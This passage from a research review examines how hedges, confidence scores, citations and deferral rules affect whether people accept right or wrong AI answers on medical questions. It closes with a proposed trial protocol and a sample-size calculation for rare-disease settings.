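If users' acceptance depends only on whether an answer is hedged, the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers they accept is (U − H) × (h_wrong − h_right). U and H are the shares of unhedged and hedged answers they accept, and h_wrong and h_right are the shares of wrong and right answers that the model hedges. Suppose users accept 80% of unhedged answers and 40% of hedged ones, and the model hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. The gap is then (0.80 − 0.40) × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. If the model hedges right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero, however strongly users react to hedging.

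*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) found a large difference between well-aimed and badly aimed hedges, though in a puzzle task rather than in medicine. The 210 British participants read recorded exchanges in which an AI picked a puzzle piece from a description, and they then decided whether to accept the AI's choice. The table shows four of the five groups, each with 41 or 42 people.

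| What participants saw | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted | Acceptance gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| The message and a description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong choices | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| The same, with hedges where the model was most uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |

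No working system could produce the third row, because the researchers used the correct answers to place the hedges. In the last row, they placed the same hedges using the model's own uncertainty, which had an AUROC of 0.5 in these exchanges, no better than guessing. Compared with the description alone, these hedges lowered acceptance of right choices by 18.5 points and of wrong ones by only 6.9 points. Hedges based on Qwen2.5-VL-32B's average token probability could do even worse on ultra-rare diseases, because that measure's AUROC there was 0.36.

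### Hedges on medical questions

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), wording affected how often people relied on an answer. They relied on it 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The figure was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's", a surprisingly large difference between phrases with such similar meanings. All the percentages are multiples of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 responses.

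An experiment in September 2023 tested whether hedges lead to better decisions. In it, 404 American crowd workers answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three groups saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, which was right on four of the eight. For two of those groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in an impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems").

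| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct final answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges moved both in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. The group without AI did best, partly because the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than current models would be on ordinary medical questions.

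The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right. When the AI was wrong, participants in the first-person group reached the correct answer 52.0% of the time with a hedge and 43.6% without one. When it was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.2%. Hedges probably helped by prompting people to check, since participants in this group reported relying on their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

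This is encouraging for common medical questions, which a search can often settle. Hedges may not work for an ultra-rare disease, because someone who responds to one by searching may find three case reports, or nothing, and be left with the model's answer and less confidence in it. Even on the searchable questions, hedges only partly offset the harm from wrong AI answers. People without AI did better on the questions the AI got wrong, answering 64.7% of them correctly.

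### Scores, reasoning steps and highlighted words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted that experiment to compare three more detailed signals. Their 192 participants had a university degree and no medical job. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no signal. The others saw one of these:

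- a bar with one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each step
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| Signal | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct final answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
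| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Word-level shading raised overall agreement significantly, from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about 6 points on both right and wrong answers, so the shading, like signal A, did not improve users' judgement, but it raised their trust instead of lowering it. The bar for the whole answer narrowed the acceptance gap, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant for either the gap or accuracy.

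Participants did less outside checking when they had the step-by-step diagram. The estimated share of questions on which they clicked a link fell from 56% to 32%, and the share on which they searched the web fell from 34% to 25%. A second analysis in the paper gives the diagram group's link-clicking rates as only 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, so the size of the drop in link-clicking is uncertain. Participants with the diagram were also less confident in their own answers, so greater confidence does not explain why they checked less. One of them explained that the tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

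However, people with the diagram targeted their remaining checks better, searching the web on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right. The group without a signal showed no clear difference. For a rare disease with few outside sources, a signal that directs attention to the doubtful step could be more useful than one that only prompts more searching.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from that of the estimation method, because each signal used a different display and a different way of estimating uncertainty. The researchers also kept signals that showed high confidence in wrong answers, to reflect how models behave. But if the percentages hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, no display could have made them useful. With 48 people per group, the study could also have missed modest effects.

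### General warnings

A general warning about AI applies equally to every answer, so it can improve people's judgement only if they work out for themselves which answers to doubt. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested warnings in a preregistered experiment with 500 American adults. One group saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The other four read cards about specific risks, each with an example of an unsuitable reply. These groups' cards differed in whether they focused on health risks and whether they explained how a model's design causes the risks.

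The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. But they did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a model. Average confidence was 3.85 among people who saw the cards and 3.97 among those who saw only the usual line, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes and did not ask participants to accept or reject a mix of right and wrong answers, so the fall in trust could correspond to either signal A or signal B.

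*Warning people about the risk of AI error* measured the decisions of 175 students, who imagined they were clinicians looking for an invented rare disease, Lyndsay Syndrome, in pictures of tissue with cells of two colours. Warning them of the AI's error rate reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted. But the students could judge each picture by its colours, and patients and most doctors have no such rule for checking a rare diagnosis they have never encountered.

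### Withholding the model's answer from clinicians

A deferral rule withholds the least reliable answers. Estimates of its benefit usually assume that, when an answer is withheld, doctors decide as well as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in a preregistered study of 259 clinicians in nine US states (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025).

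The patients had acute respiratory failure, a common condition in hospitals. A conventional AI program, not a language model, scored the likelihood that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, three possible causes with different standard treatments. A patient could have several or none. Clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For half of the clinicians, the program withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it "defers to you". It also withheld a few correct predictions, to imitate an imperfect rule. The table covers only the diagnoses for which the program's prediction was wrong or withheld.

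| Setting | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. After a deferral, clinicians missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did without AI, about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions. Their diagnoses followed a similar pattern. The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

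Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent. All the clinicians had first confirmed that a deferral expressed no opinion, so explaining this once doesn't seem to be enough. They may also have thought more readily of the causes for which the program did show a score. Another possibility is fatigue, because everyone treated the patients without AI first.

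Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test the difference between these groups, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so experience with the tools may not explain the smaller rise.

The phenotype retriever's reliability rule never flagged patients with only one or two recorded findings, so the same effect could leave them worse off than if their doctors had no tool. Developers should also count missed diagnoses as a harm of deferral when they set the confidence threshold.

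### Confidence scores and citations for clinicians

Few recent studies have shown doctors a model's confidence and measured what they did with it. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts looked at images of blood cells with a program's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had misleadingly low uncertainty scores. Because every expert saw the scores, the study can't show whether seeing them changed how often the experts agreed.

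Evidence for an answer may influence people more than a confidence score does. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment outside medicine, found that a model's confidence poorly predicted whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

Chanda and colleagues examined how doctors use citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each, then saw a language model's answer and the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the answer, then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

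| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to the model when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the model was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

It was reasonable for physicians to trust an answer more when a source appeared to support it. The model was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians judging a question found a supporting source, compared with 66% otherwise. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians who had been right on their own usually abandoned their answer.

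The size of this effect is uncertain because the second column includes only 48 decisions. The physicians' judgements also weren't random, since those who already doubted their first answer may have been more inclined both to see support in a source and to change their minds. An experiment that randomly varied the citations would settle this. It would be especially useful for rare diseases, where a case report on one similar patient can appear to support the wrong diagnosis and doctors have little else to compare it with.

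### Why these results may not carry over to rare diseases

No published experiment appears to test how an uncertainty signal changes the decisions of rare-disease patients, their families or their specialists. The closest studies either lack a signal or don't measure decisions. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* reports a randomized trial in which physicians diagnosed five cases each, with or without a model. The trial measured accuracy, time and how helpful the physicians found the model, but not the effect of showing its confidence. Yang and colleagues had clinicians diagnose 110 rare-disease cases alone and again two weeks later with the model's reasoning. Everyone had the model's help the second time, so any improvement could be partly due to having seen the cases before. The reviewers in the Boston Children's Hospital study did see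 the model's confidence, but the study had no comparison group without it.

Research on patients consists mostly of surveys and expert grading of the model's replies. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* asked 115 American patients and parents whether AI had influenced their medical decisions, but their answers can't establish whether that influence was good or bad. Only one of the 12 studies that Zhan and colleagues reviewed explored how effective the communication was.

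Rare-disease patients might respond differently from the crowd workers. Many know more about their condition than their local doctor does. They may catch errors that the crowd workers missed, but they may also reject a correct answer that conflicts with what they learned years ago. Some already doubt the models. In a survey described in Bionews' *Rare disease patients are adopting AI faster than they are trusting it* (2026), a person with scleroderma wrote, "My disease is too rare for AI to have enough good data." That person would learn nothing new from a general warning, but a signal that identified which answers to trust might help. Bionews sells services based on its rare-disease readership and surveyed its own readers, so its figures are weak evidence of how common this view is.

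Second opinions are also harder to get for rare diseases. "Check with a specialist" is easy advice to follow for a rash, but the nearest expert on an ultra-rare disease may be in another country. A hedge that would prompt most people to see a doctor could lead patients with such a disease to act on the answer anyway or to give up.

After years without an answer, a patient may accept any diagnosis that fits, or trust nobody. Many also arrive with a wrong diagnosis from a doctor, and a model may repeat it. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people diagnosed invented patients and then received AI recommendations scripted to agree or disagree with them, regardless of the right diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI disagreed and 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement also made them more confident. The measures relative AI reliance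 and relative self-reliance both leave out cases where the person and the model make the same error, so a trial on rare diseases has to count those separately.

### A protocol for a trial

The trial proposed here compares three groups. The first sees the model's answers without an uncertainty signal, the second sees them with the model's actual signals, such as recalibrated percentages, and the third sees them with the same signals shuffled at random among the answers. If the shuffled signals help as much as the real ones, the benefit comes from general caution or extra checking rather than from the information in the signals. Because shuffled signals can mislead, the researchers must give all participants the correct answers at the end.

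Clinicians and patients need separate trials. Clinicians would diagnose cases from written records. Patients and relatives would answer questions about inheritance, check-ups or the strength of the evidence for a treatment. Half the questions would be about their own disease and half about another rare disease. Comparing the two halves would show whether people who know a disease well use the uncertainty signal differently.

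The steps for each participant are:

1. Read the case or question, answer it alone and rate their confidence.
2. See the model's answer, with or without the signal. Links and web search stay available, and the software records their use.
3. Accept the answer, give a different one, or ask for a named test or referral.
4. Rate their confidence again.

Each person would judge 12 answers, six right and six wrong. Three of each should concern ultra-rare diseases, so that people can't use rarity to tell whether the model is right. The model's errors and confidence figures should come from a random sample of its output in each category, because hand-picked examples could make the signal look better than it is.

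The main outcome is the acceptance gap in the final decisions. The researchers would first compare the real signal with no signal, and then, only if that difference is significant, with the shuffled one. They should also report:

- the acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, with a limit, set in advance, on how far the first may fall
- relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance
- missed diagnoses, and errors that the participant shared with the model
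- outside checks, time taken and requests for tests or referrals.

The sample size depends on the number of model answers as well as the number of participants. A signal may help a great deal on one case and mislead on the next, and more participants can't make up for having too few cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ in the acceptance gap at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs roughly

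2σ²/n + 2τ²/m ≤ (δ / 2.8)²

Here n is the number of participants per group, m is the number of right answers in the whole collection, which has an equal number of wrong ones, and σ² is the variance of participants' acceptance gaps. If people accept about 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and each participant sees six of each, the variance from chance alone is (0.16 + 0.25)/6, or 0.068. Allowing for real differences between people raises σ² to about 0.09. The standard deviation of the signal's effect across answers is τ, assumed here to be 20 percentage points, so τ² is 0.04.

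| True difference in the gap | Per group, with 60 right and 60 wrong answers | Per group, with 150 right and 150 wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | No number is enough | 243 |
| 15 points | 118 | 78 |
| 20 points | 48 | 40 |

Perfectly aimed hedges produced a difference of about 15 points in the puzzle experiment, so a real signal will probably produce a smaller one. With 300 answers and three groups, detecting a 15-point difference takes 234 participants, and detecting a 10-point difference takes 729. A small pilot should measure σ and τ first, because the values assumed for them are guesses.

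The larger collection of answers is feasible. It needs 75 right answers on ultra-rare diseases, which a model with 20% accuracy would produce from about 375 cases. Those cases should cover as many diseases as possible.

Finally, the researchers should reweight the results to the model's accuracy in the intended clinic, since its accuracy there will rarely be 50%. Recruitment may be the hardest part. Jabbour and colleagues recruited 259 hospital clinicians, enough for the 15-point version, but specialists in rare diseases are much scarcer. The American survey of patients and parents collected 115 responses between November 2025 and January 2026, so a patient trial would probably have to recruit through patient organisations in several countries.
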